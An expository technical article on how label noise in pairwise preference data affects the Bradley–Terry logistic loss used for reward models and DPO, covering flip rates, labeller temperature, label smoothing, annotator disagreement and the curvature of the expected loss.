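# Label noise in preference-learning losses and the smoothness of the optimisation landscape

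## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

Preference learning trains a model on judgements such as "this response is better than that one". It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for quality. Developers of language models use it to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for responses people like more. The judgements come from human labellers or other models, and some are wrong or close to arbitrary. This label noise changes the function that training minimises, which affects both the parameters training reaches and how quickly it reaches them.

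*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask labellers to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Comparisons are popular because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer.

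The last phase depends entirely on the fitted reward, a proxy for a true reward that nobody observes. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, optimising the fitted reward further risks lowering the true one.

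### The Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label for the response that the labeller preferred. The standard model of such labels is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had already used the same idea in the 1920s to rate players from tournament results. It gives each response a reward r and sets

P(y₁ preferred) = σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / T), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

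The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at u = 0, so when two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The reward difference is measured in units of the temperature T. A difference of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance at T = 1 but only a 62% chance at T = 4. Chess ratings follow the same curve with a temperature of about 174 points, so a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.

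Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what the formula assumes about labellers. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each labeller adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total, so the only randomness is in who labels the pair. If the biases follow independent Gumbel distributions (a skewed bell curve) with scale b, then the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, and y₁ wins with probability σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/b). On this account, the temperature is the spread of the labellers' biases. Gaussian biases would give a slightly different curve, the one in Louis Thurstone's 1927 model. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to its better fit with data and easier mathematics.

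The same paper notes that in reward modelling a response typically appears in only one comparison. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million matches, or over 26,000 matches per model. A single comparison is not enough to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to predict the reward from features of the text and apply what it learns from one pair to others. If the reward is a linear function of the features, the task reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

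### The logistic loss on one pair

Write d for the difference between the rewards that the model assigns to y₁ and y₂, and z = d/T for the number that goes into σ. Maximum likelihood chooses the rewards that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If the label favours y₁, the model gave that outcome the probability σ(z). For independent labels the probabilities multiply; the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. One pair therefore contributes

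−log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z))

when the label favours y₁, and −log σ(−z) when it favours y₂, because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z). This is the logistic loss. It equals 0.69 at z = 0, falls to 0.13 at z = 2 and climbs to 2.13 at z = −2.

The slope of the loss is −σ(−z), where σ(−z) is the probability the model gave to the response the labeller rejected. The slope is −0.12 at z = 2 and −0.88 at z = −2. A pair whose label disagrees with the model's ordering therefore changes the rewards much more than a pair whose label agrees, whether or not the label is correct.

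The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Rewards of 3 and 1 give the same loss as rewards of 103 and 101, so we can't distinguish the two cases by comparing responses to one prompt, however many comparisons we collect. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and show that equivalent rewards lead to the same preference probabilities and the same optimal language model in the reinforcement learning phase. The undetermined constant is therefore harmless, and developers often choose it so that the average reward is zero.

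The comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards either. Rewards of 3 and 1 at T = 1 fit as well as 6 and 2 at T = 2, so most papers set T to 1 and let the scale of the rewards adjust. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same best response. This is correct for choosing the best of several candidates. Under a KL penalty, however, the optimal language model weights each response by an exponential of its reward, so the size of a reward difference matters as much as its sign.

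### DPO and the letter β

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from a known formula for the language model π that best trades reward against the KL penalty: π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where π_ref is the reference model (usually the starting model), β is the weight of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the rewards of two responses are subtracted. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is called the implicit reward. If h is the log-probability ratio log(π/π_ref) of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the DPO loss is −log σ(βh). This is the reward-model loss with h in place of d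 and β in place of 1/T, so an analysis of −log σ(d/T) as a function of a single number covers both methods. For example, if β = 0.1 and training has raised the preferred response's probability, relative to the reference model, ten times as much as the rejected response's, then h = 2.3 and z = βh = 0.23, and the model's implied probability of preferring the first response is 56%.

Papers on preference noise use β in opposite ways. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write the preference probability as σ(βh), as DPO does, so a larger β makes the curve steeper. Aouad and colleagues divide the reward difference by β, so a larger β means noisier labels. With β = 0.1 and a difference of 1, the first convention gives a probability of 52% and the second gives 99.995%. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, uses β for the upper bound on curvature, which most other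 texts call L.

The symbols in the table keep one meaning from here on. The right-hand column follows a single pair whose true rewards differ by 2.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Reward gap: true reward of y₁ minus true reward of y₂ | 2 |
| T* | Temperature of the labeller | 1 |
| p | Clean preference probability, σ(Δ/T*) | 0.881 |
| ε | Flip rate: probability, below one half, of a label recorded the wrong way round | 0.1 |
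| q | Observed preference probability; under uniform flips, ε + (1 − 2ε)p | 0.805 |
| d | Margin: model's reward for y₁ minus its reward for y₂ | 1 |
| T | Temperature of the model (1/β in DPO) | 1 |
| z | Scaled margin, d/T | 1 |

In the example, the model predicts σ(1) = 0.731, which is lower than both p and q. With clean labels, the best-fitting margin d satisfies d/T = Δ/T*, so a model whose temperature matches the labeller's recovers the true gap. A model with T = 2 would fit d = 4 for the same pair.

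### Step size, curvature and conditioning

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope and moves downhill in proportion to it. For a single parameter w and a loss f, the update is w ← w − ηf′(w), where η is the step size. The largest safe η depends on the curvature, the second derivative f″, which measures how fast the slope changes.

The function f(w) = ½·20·w² has curvature 20 everywhere and its minimum at 0. Its slope is 20w, so each gradient descent step with step size η multiplies w by 1 − 20η. With η = 0.01, the error shrinks to 80% of its size at every step. With η = 0.05, which is one divided by the curvature, the first step lands exactly on the minimum. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use larger step sizes of 0.09 and 0.11. At 0.09 the factor is −0.8, so w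 jumps across the minimum at each step but still gets closer to it. At 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the error has grown sixfold. The threshold between convergence and divergence is η = 2/20 = 0.1, or in general two divided by the curvature.

When directions differ in curvature, using a single step size can make convergence slow in the flatter ones. Suppose we add a second parameter v with curvature 1, so that the loss is ½(20w² + v²). The curvature in w still limits the step size to 0.1. At η = 0.05, the error in w vanishes in one step, while the error in v shrinks by only 5% per step and takes 90 steps to fall a hundredfold. If v had a curvature of 0.2, the same reduction would take 459 steps.

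The curvature of most losses varies from place to place, so the theory uses bounds on it. The smoothness constant L is an upper bound on the curvature. A function is strongly convex if the curvature also has a positive lower bound, μ. The condition number κ is L/μ, which is 20 in the example with w and v, and 100 with the flatter v. With many parameters, the curvature is described by a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. L and μ then bound its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions.

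Chewi proves that gradient descent with any step size up to 1/L never raises the loss. On a strongly convex function, with the step size set to 1/L, 2κ·log(R/δ) steps are enough to reduce the distance to the minimum from R to δ. This rate is geometric, so each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps. The bound is conservative. For κ = 20 and a hundredfold reduction in distance, it gives 185 steps, whereas the example needed 90, and 47 would be enough with a step size of 2/(L + μ). Without strong convexity, the guarantee is far weaker. The gap between the current loss and the lowest one is then at most LR²/(2N) after N steps, so a hundred times the accuracy may take a hundred times as many steps.

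Multiplying the whole loss by 2 doubles both L and μ, so the safe step size halves and their ratio κ stays the same. Once the step size is retuned, training takes as many steps as before. Higher curvature at the minimum speeds up training only if the step size is held fixed or the curvature rises more there than elsewhere.

Neural networks do not have a fixed L that can be known before training. Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers by gradient descent on the full dataset and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It tended to rise to 2/η, the threshold from the quadratic, and then stay there or slightly above, while the loss kept falling unevenly. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation based on the fact that the total drop in loss is finite. Under certain conditions, this forces a weighted average of the curvature along the path towards 2/η.

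### What "smooth" means

In optimisation, "smooth" means only that the second derivative is bounded. Chewi warns in a footnote that it does not mean "infinitely differentiable". People also use the word more loosely for a landscape where gradient descent converges quickly because the minimum is well conditioned, with a condition number κ not far above 1, or for a flat region, where both the slope and the curvature are close to zero.

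The logistic loss on one pair, −log σ(z), shows that a smooth loss can have a large flat region and no minimum. Its second derivative in z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which never exceeds ¼, so a gradient step size of 4 is safe everywhere. But the loss keeps falling as z grows, so it has no minimum. It is also nearly flat for large positive z. At z = 6, a step size of 4 moves z by only 0.01, compared with almost 4 at z = −6.

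This curvature has a positive lower bound only over a bounded range of z. Between z = −2 and z = 2, the largest curvature is 2.4 times the smallest, and between −6 and 6 it is about 100 times. Garrigos and Gower (2023) similarly note in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* that logistic functions typically satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on every bounded set but not on the whole space. This condition is weaker than strong convexity but also guarantees a geometric rate of convergence.

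A function can be flat far from its minimum and sharply curved near it. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) analyses such functions, whose second derivative is largest at the minimum and shrinks with distance. If the minimum is at 0, gradient descent converges when the step size η is below 2/f″(0). Above that value the minimum is unstable, and the iterates can end up oscillating around it at a distance that increases with η. A step size large enough to cross the flat region quickly may therefore be too large to converge to the minimum.

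## What makes a preference label noisy

A recorded label can favour the worse response because the labeller found the two responses about equally good, clicked the wrong button or lost track of a long answer. Researchers call all of these noise, and some also use the word for a training technique that softens labels on purpose. For a given pair, the expected logistic loss depends on the labels only through the observed preference probability q, so any kind of label noise affects that loss only by changing q.

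### Four things called noise

Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels are random even when no labeller makes a mistake. For the earlier example pair, with Δ = 2 and T* = 1, the clean preference probability p is 0.881. About 12% of the labels therefore favour the response with the lower reward, and a model that predicts 88% for the higher-reward response is exactly right. The frequency of these minority labels shows how large the reward gap is, whereas labels from labellers with a temperature near zero would show only which response is better.

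A uniform flip happens after the labeller has chosen. With the same probability ε for every pair, the dataset records the opposite of the choice. The recorded label favours the first response if the labeller preferred it and no flip occurred, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or if the labeller preferred the second response and a flip did occur, which has probability ε(1 − p). The sum is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

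Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Flips therefore shrink every pair's distance from one half by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, which is 0.8 at ε = 0.1. The factor stays positive as long as ε is below one half, so the response that most labellers prefer still gets most of the recorded votes.

Random guessing has the same effect as flipping labels at half the rate. If a labeller guesses at random on a fraction a of the pairs and judges the others properly, then q = a/2 + (1 − a)p, which is the formula for a flip rate of a/2. For example, guessing on one pair in five adds as much noise as flipping one label in ten.

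The flip rate ε may also vary from pair to pair, for instance because people make more mistakes on long answers. The formula for q still holds for each pair, with that pair's ε.

In label smoothing, by contrast, the developer leaves the recorded label unchanged but computes the loss with the soft target (1 − ε, ε) instead of (1, 0), as if the labeller had given most of a vote to one response and the rest to the other.

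### Flips compared with a higher temperature

A single pair is not enough to distinguish flipped labels from a less decisive labeller. The pair with Δ = 2 has q = 0.805 if T* = 1 and 10% of the labels are flipped, but also if no labels are flipped and T* = 1.41. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing pairs with different gaps.

| Reward gap Δ | No flips, T* = 1 | 10% flips, T* = 1 | No flips, T* = 1.41 |
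|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.598 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.986 |

Uniform flips keep q between ε and 1 − ε, however large the gap Δ. At Δ = 6, about 10% of labels are wrong under uniform flips, compared with only 1.4% under the higher temperature. As the gap grows further, q approaches 1 under the higher temperature but levels off at 0.9 under uniform flips.

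Doubling the temperature T* halves Δ/T*, which reduces the odds of a correct label to their square root. If labellers get a pair right 90% of the time, doubling the temperature reduces the odds from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy. A flip rate of 18.75% would also lower accuracy on that pair to 75%. But on a pair that labellers get right 99% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers accuracy to 91%, while the same flip rate lowers it to 81%.

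Using one higher temperature for every pair only rescales the rewards that a reward model learns. The model fits smaller differences between responses but ranks them in the same order. No rescaling of the true rewards reproduces the column with flips.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines separate noise models for mislabelled and uncertain preferences. The ε-mislabelled dataset starts from a noise-free dataset, in which every pair has a definite winner, and reverses each label with probability ε. Every pair then has q equal to 1 − ε or ε, regardless of the size of the gap Δ. The ω-uncertain dataset samples each label with probability σ(Δ/ω), so ω is the labeller's temperature T*, and no labels are flipped. The formula q = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ/T*) covers both models, giving the mislabelled dataset as T* goes to zero and the uncertain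 one when ε is zero.

Im and Li prove generalisation guarantees for mislabelled data and extend them to uncertain data by converting each ω into a single equivalent flip rate. This conversion depends on their assumption that the network's representations cluster tightly around two directions, one for each preferred answer, so in high dimensions the reward gaps vary little relative to their size. In a dataset that mixes obvious pairs with close ones, no single flip rate could be equivalent to a temperature.

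### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, consider it unrealistic to assume that mistakes are equally likely on all content. They split annotation into two stages. The labeller first forms a judgement that follows the Bradley–Terry model, and an outside cause, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, may then reverse it. The observed probability is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) as before, but each pair now has its own ε.

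FA-DPO predicts the flip rate ε of a preference pair by logistic regression on six features. These are the average and the absolute difference, across the two responses, of their length, their improbability under the language model, and their implicit reward. Length is included because long responses tire annotators, and improbability because improbable text tends to be harder to read. Swapping the two responses changes none of these features, so the predicted flip rate stays the same. FA-DPO then uses the estimate in its training loss.

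With a separate ε for every pair, each q depends on two unknowns, and flips can produce the same labels as any other kind of noise that leaves the majority in place. For example, if labellers' temperature doubles from 1 to 2, solving the formula for ε shows that a flip rate of 25% on near-ties, 20% at Δ = 2 and 4.5% at Δ = 6 would produce exactly the same labels. Xu and colleagues can estimate a flip rate only because they restrict how it may vary with the six features. If hard pairs are just pairs with small gaps, part of the flip rate estimated by the regression may be ordinary Bradley–Terry randomness rather than mistakes.

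### Smoothing and flipping in expectation

For a target t between 0 and 1, the logistic loss −t log σ(z) − (1 − t) log σ(−z) is linear in t, so if t is random, the expected loss depends only on the average of t. If the labeller's original label is 1 with probability p, flipping it at rate ε makes t equal to 1 with probability q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) and 0 otherwise, so t averages q. Smoothing the original label at rate ε instead makes t equal to 1 − ε with probability p and ε with probability 1 − p, which also averages q. The expected loss is therefore the same function of z in both cases, with the same slope, curvature and minimum.

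Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove this for any two labelling schemes whose averages match the true preference probability, and the same argument works for a shared average of q. The result also holds for their version of the hinge loss, which is affine in the label too. They wanted to use graded answers such as "slightly better", which developers often discard. The Llama 3 team, for example, collected four grades of preference, treated the top two as identical and discarded the others. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, so that the answer could enter the loss as a target of 0.75.

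Flipping and smoothing labels are equivalent only on average. The slope of the loss in z is σ(z) − t, so any randomness in the target t carries over to the gradient. For the pair with p = 0.881, the variance of the slope is p(1 − p) = 0.105 with unmodified labels. Flipping with ε = 0.1 raises it to q(1 − q) = 0.157, while smoothing with the same ε lowers it to (1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p) = 0.067. The difference is ε(1 − ε) = 0.09 for every value of p. When a pair has an obvious winner, so that p is close to 1, the variance is near zero with smoothing but about 0.09 with flipping.

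The granularity of preference labels matters when the dataset is finite. Liu and colleagues prove that finer-grained labels with the same average reduce the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random labels. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer grades were also more accurate. Real label flips also happen only once, when someone records the label, so each pass over the data repeats the same wrong answer instead of drawing a new one that might cancel it.

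Since smoothing imitates flips, it can't undo them. If a developer knows that 10% of the labels are flips and smooths at 10% in response, the average target becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)q = 2ε(1 − ε) + (1 − 2ε)²p.

Smoothing labels by ε after they have already been flipped at rate ε gives the same average target as a single flip rate of 2ε(1 − ε). This is slightly less than 2ε because a label reversed twice ends up correct. At ε = 0.1 the combined rate is 18%, and the average target for the example pair falls from 0.805 to 0.744, further from the clean value of 0.881. Smoothing may still help by discouraging overconfident predictions, but a method that aims to recover p has to move the target in the opposite direction.

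### Simulated labellers

Researchers who test a training algorithm against noise need to know which labels are wrong, so they often use a program to label the pairs. Many follow *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark in which simulated robots walk or handle objects and a formula gives the true reward. The program compares two short clips of behaviour. It skips the pair if neither clip earns enough reward, and it reports a tie if their rewards are nearly equal. A tie enters the loss as a target of one half. For all other pairs, the program samples a preference from the Bradley–Terry model and reverses it with probability ε. It can also be myopic, giving less weight to rewards early in the clip. With the benchmark's discount of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps before the end has 35% of its full weight.

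Lee and colleagues simulate labellers that each have one fault. The "mistake" labeller always identifies the better clip but reverses 10% of its answers, so q is 0.9 or 0.1 for every pair. The "stochastic" labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model at a temperature of 1 and never reverses an answer. The "myopic" labeller always gives the same answer to the same pair, even when it is wrong, so asking again would never expose the error. This error is a systematic bias, with a wrong Δ and an ε of zero.

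Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, which coped well with perfect labels, ties and skipped pairs but often did badly with either the stochastic or the mistake-prone labeller. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, labels that included ties or left out some pairs worked better than perfect ones. A perfect labeller who must always name a winner gives a nearly equal pair the same label as a very unequal one.

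Later work has kept parts of B-Pref's scheme. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, chose the mistake-prone labeller for their experiments because it had done the most damage. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, report results with both perfect labels and B-Pref's noisy ones. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, sample labels from the Bradley–Terry model and add no other noise. Labels described as noisy can therefore have errors mostly on close pairs in one paper and equally on all pairs in another.

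### How much people disagree

Human labels can't be checked against a formula, so researchers measure how well annotators agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the individual annotations behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and *HelpSteer2* (2024) has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this count, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

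Cohen's κ is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The weighted version, which penalises large disagreements more, was reported as 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Published agreement can be much higher, partly because curators filter the labels. The initial helpfulness scores in *HelpSteer2* had a κ of 0.465. The developers then kept the three annotators per sample who agreed most and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, which raised κ to 0.706. This kind of filtering raises agreement whether or not the discarded labels were mistakes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor with 40,476 samples, reports 0.890. The 0.706 and 0.890 figures describe the labels in released datasets and are a poor guide to how people answer before curation.

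The measured rate of disagreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges compared research ideas generated by language models. They avoided contradicting each other in 90% of cases but gave exactly the same answer in only 44%, because one judge often declared a tie where another picked a winner. The disagreement rate is therefore 10% if only opposite answers count and 56% if every difference counts.

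Even a clean agreement rate does not determine the flip rate. For *TaP* (2025), three PhD students labelled 300 pairs of responses and agreed nearly 80% of the time. Ignoring ties, two independent labellers agree on a pair with probability q² + (1 − q)², where q is the probability that a labeller prefers the first response. An agreement rate of 80% could mean that every pair has an obvious winner and 11% of the labels are flips. It could also mean that no labels are flips, and that labellers are unanimous on 60% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 40%.

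Collecting more labels per pair gives a better estimate of q. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the share of annotators who chose each response as a soft label, on four datasets that include MultiPref and HelpSteer2. These estimates are coarse. With four labels and a true q of 0.8, the standard error is 0.2. Many public datasets don't allow even a coarse estimate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison and notes that in some datasets each annotator rates a different set of responses. Even a perfect estimate of q would not determine p and ε, because q = 0.8 fits p = 0.8 with no flips, p = 0.875 with 10% flips, and p = 1 with 20% flips.

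### Why disagreement is not the same as error

Two people can disagree about a pair without either having made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and three of them then classified 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. Differences over how long a response should be played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and prompts open to more than one reading in 20% and 22%. Hallucinations and other faults in the responses, which one annotator may have missed or taken less seriously, played a part in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. The sample is small and the classification involves judgement, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports that even trained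 annotators kept meeting pairs that were ambiguous or depended on context.

Differences in taste change p but not ε. If 70% of people prefer the shorter of two answers and none of them ever slips, then p = 0.7 and ε = 0, and a reward model that predicts 70% is correct for that population. A developer who treated the other 30% as flips would be correcting labels that aren't wrong. Im and Li cite studies that put the noise in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, above 25%. Such a figure depends on someone's standard for the correct answer, and disagreement alone doesn't provide one.

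Asking the same person twice removes differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side in 68% of cases. The other 32% are not all reversals, because a repeat answer could also be a tie. If they were all reversals, and all pairs were alike, people would be taking their usual side 80% of the time. Participants repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first called "much better" (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (59%). A temperature model predicts that stronger preferences are repeated more often, while a model that flips firm opinions at a uniform rate does not. With so few pairs, though, the difference could be chance.

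Inconsistency within one person can also have several causes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators had rated similar prompts at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, and in 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no opinion but answers anyway. In other cases, people form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention, or misread the task. Of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions can't be used as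 flip rates, because the ratings were of single responses and a 15-point change doesn't necessarily reverse a comparison.

A non-attitude in a pairwise comparison produces a coin-toss label, which the formula for uniform flips covers. The formula fits less well when inconsistent annotators lean in one direction, as they did in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful by 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that richer noise models could describe such patterns, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering out these annotators improves a reward model.

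If errors are more common in one direction than the other, the recorded majority can be wrong. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the first response and 40% prefer the second. If 30% of the first group's labels are reversed but only 5% of the second group's are, the share of labels recorded for the first response is q = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.44. Most labels then favour the second response, and collecting more labels with the same error rates would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

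## The expected logistic loss and its curvature

The recorded label on a pair favours the first response with probability q, so the expected logistic loss is

ℓ(z) = −q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log σ(−z).

By changing q, label noise moves the minimum, but it has no effect on how sharply the function bends at any given z.

### The loss as a divergence

Take two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability q and one that lands heads with probability s. The KL divergence between them is

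KL(q ‖ s) = q log(q/s) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − s)).

It is zero when s = q and positive otherwise. Setting s = σ(z) and expanding the logarithms gives

ℓ(z) = KL(q ‖ σ(z)) + H(q), where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

H(q) is the entropy of the label, the part of the loss that no model can remove. For the example pair with Δ = 2 and T* = 1, H(q) is 0.365 with clean labels and 0.494 with 10% flips, so the flips raise the lowest achievable loss by about a third. A model with z = 1 has an expected loss of 0.509 with the same flips, and only 0.015 of that is divergence. A higher loss on a noisier dataset therefore doesn't mean that the reward model is worse.

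*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this divergence to unify several training methods, each of which compares the model's scaled margin with a target gap. Standard DPO has an infinite target gap because it treats the recorded winner as certain to win (q = 1), so the entropy is zero and the divergence reduces to −log σ(z). Label smoothing with a target probability of 0.9 has a target gap of log 9, or about 2.2. The paper calls KL(target ‖ model) the "backward" divergence, but most texts call it "forward" and use "reverse" for KL(model ‖ target), which responds to noise differently.

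The infinite target matters when a pair has only one label, or several that all agree. Rho (2025) explains in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that unanimous annotators make the estimated reward gap infinite, and the DPO loss then pushes the fitted margin up without limit. The expected loss avoids this because it includes the opposing labels that other annotators, or the same ones on another day, would have given. It describes training well when many similar pairs share the same parameters, because the model then can't fit each recorded label separately.

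### Averaging over pairs

A training set contains many prompts and pairs. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, write the loss on unlimited data as an expectation over prompts x and over response pairs drawn from some sampling distribution. With the divergence in place of the logarithms, this becomes

E[KL(q(x, y₁, y₂) ‖ σ(z(x, y₁, y₂)))] + E[H(q(x, y₁, y₂))].

Because the second term doesn't depend on the model, training on the logistic loss minimises the expected divergence between the observed preference probabilities and the model's.

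If some reward function matches q on every pair, every divergence is zero and that function is the best fit regardless of how often each pair occurs. Otherwise, the best fit depends on those frequencies. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves this dependence for any preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce. Uniform label flips create such preferences even when the clean preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

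Suppose three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, with T = T* = 1 and 10% of labels flipped. If each pair is fitted separately, the margin is 1.42 for each pair of neighbours and 2.05 for the outer pair. But a single reward function requires the outer margin to equal the sum of the other two, which is 2.83 when computed from unrounded values. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit has margins of 1.21 between neighbours and 2.43 between the extremes. If the dataset leaves out the outer pair, the neighbours keep their margins of 1.42 and the fitted rewards imply 2.83 for the extremes. With clean labels, the fitted margins would be 2, 2 and 4 in either case.

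### Noise as a linear tilt

Since −log σ(−z) = log(1 + e^z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) + z, the expected loss simplifies to

ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) + (1 − q)z.

The first term is the loss for a label that always favours the first response. The second is linear in z, and its slope is the share of labels that favour the other response. Uniform flips raise that share from 1 − p to 1 − p + ε(2p − 1), which only adds ε(2p − 1)z to the clean loss. At ε = 0.1 the extra term is 0.076z for a gap of 2 and 0.0999z for a gap of 8. For an exact tie it is zero, because flipping evenly split labels leaves them evenly split. Since the extra term is linear in z, it shifts the minimum without changing the curvature at any z.

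Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, split the loss more symmetrically. They separate any loss into an even part, which is the same for z and −z, and an odd part, which changes sign. For the logistic loss the odd part is the line −z/2. Averaged over labels, this gives

ℓ(z) = log(2 cosh(z/2)) − (q − ½)z.

The even part of the expected loss does not depend on the label, so label flips change only the linear part. They multiply q − ½ by 1 − 2ε, which makes the slope less steep. For the example pair, the linear part changes from −0.381z to −0.305z.

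Patrini and colleagues prove the same split for whole datasets when the model is linear. The label-free part is the average loss when every example is given both labels. The labels enter only through one vector, the average of each example's input features multiplied by the sign of its label. The squared loss also splits this way, but the hinge loss doesn't. They point out that adding a linear term preserves convexity. It also leaves the second derivative unchanged.

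### Slope, minimum and second derivative

The slope of log(1 + e^(−z)) is −σ(−z). Adding the slope of the line, 1 − q, gives

ℓ′(z) = σ(z) − q,

the model's probability minus the observed one. The slope is zero when σ(z) = q, so the minimum is at

z = log(q/(1 − q)),

the log-odds of the recorded label. With clean labels this is Δ/T*. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive both minima for DPO and attribute the bias of standard DPO under noise to the distance between them. Chowdhury and colleagues make the same point about the log-odds. For the example pair, 10% flips move the minimum from 2 to 1.42, and more data of the same kind would not move it back.

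The slope can be tiny far from the minimum. With clean labels, it is only −0.006 when the true gap is 8 and the margin is 5. Feng and colleagues address this by choosing which responses to compare. To a first approximation, their theoretical sampling scheme makes the differences between probabilities average out to differences between reward gaps. In their experiments, which used a reward model in place of human labellers, a practical version of the scheme reduced annotation and computing costs by over 40% in iterative DPO.

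Differentiating the slope once more gives

ℓ″(z) = σ(z)σ(−z).

The observed probability q is an additive constant in the slope, so it disappears from the second derivative. The earlier bound of ¼, which the curvature reaches at z = 0, therefore holds for clean labels, labels with 10% flips and labels assigned at random.

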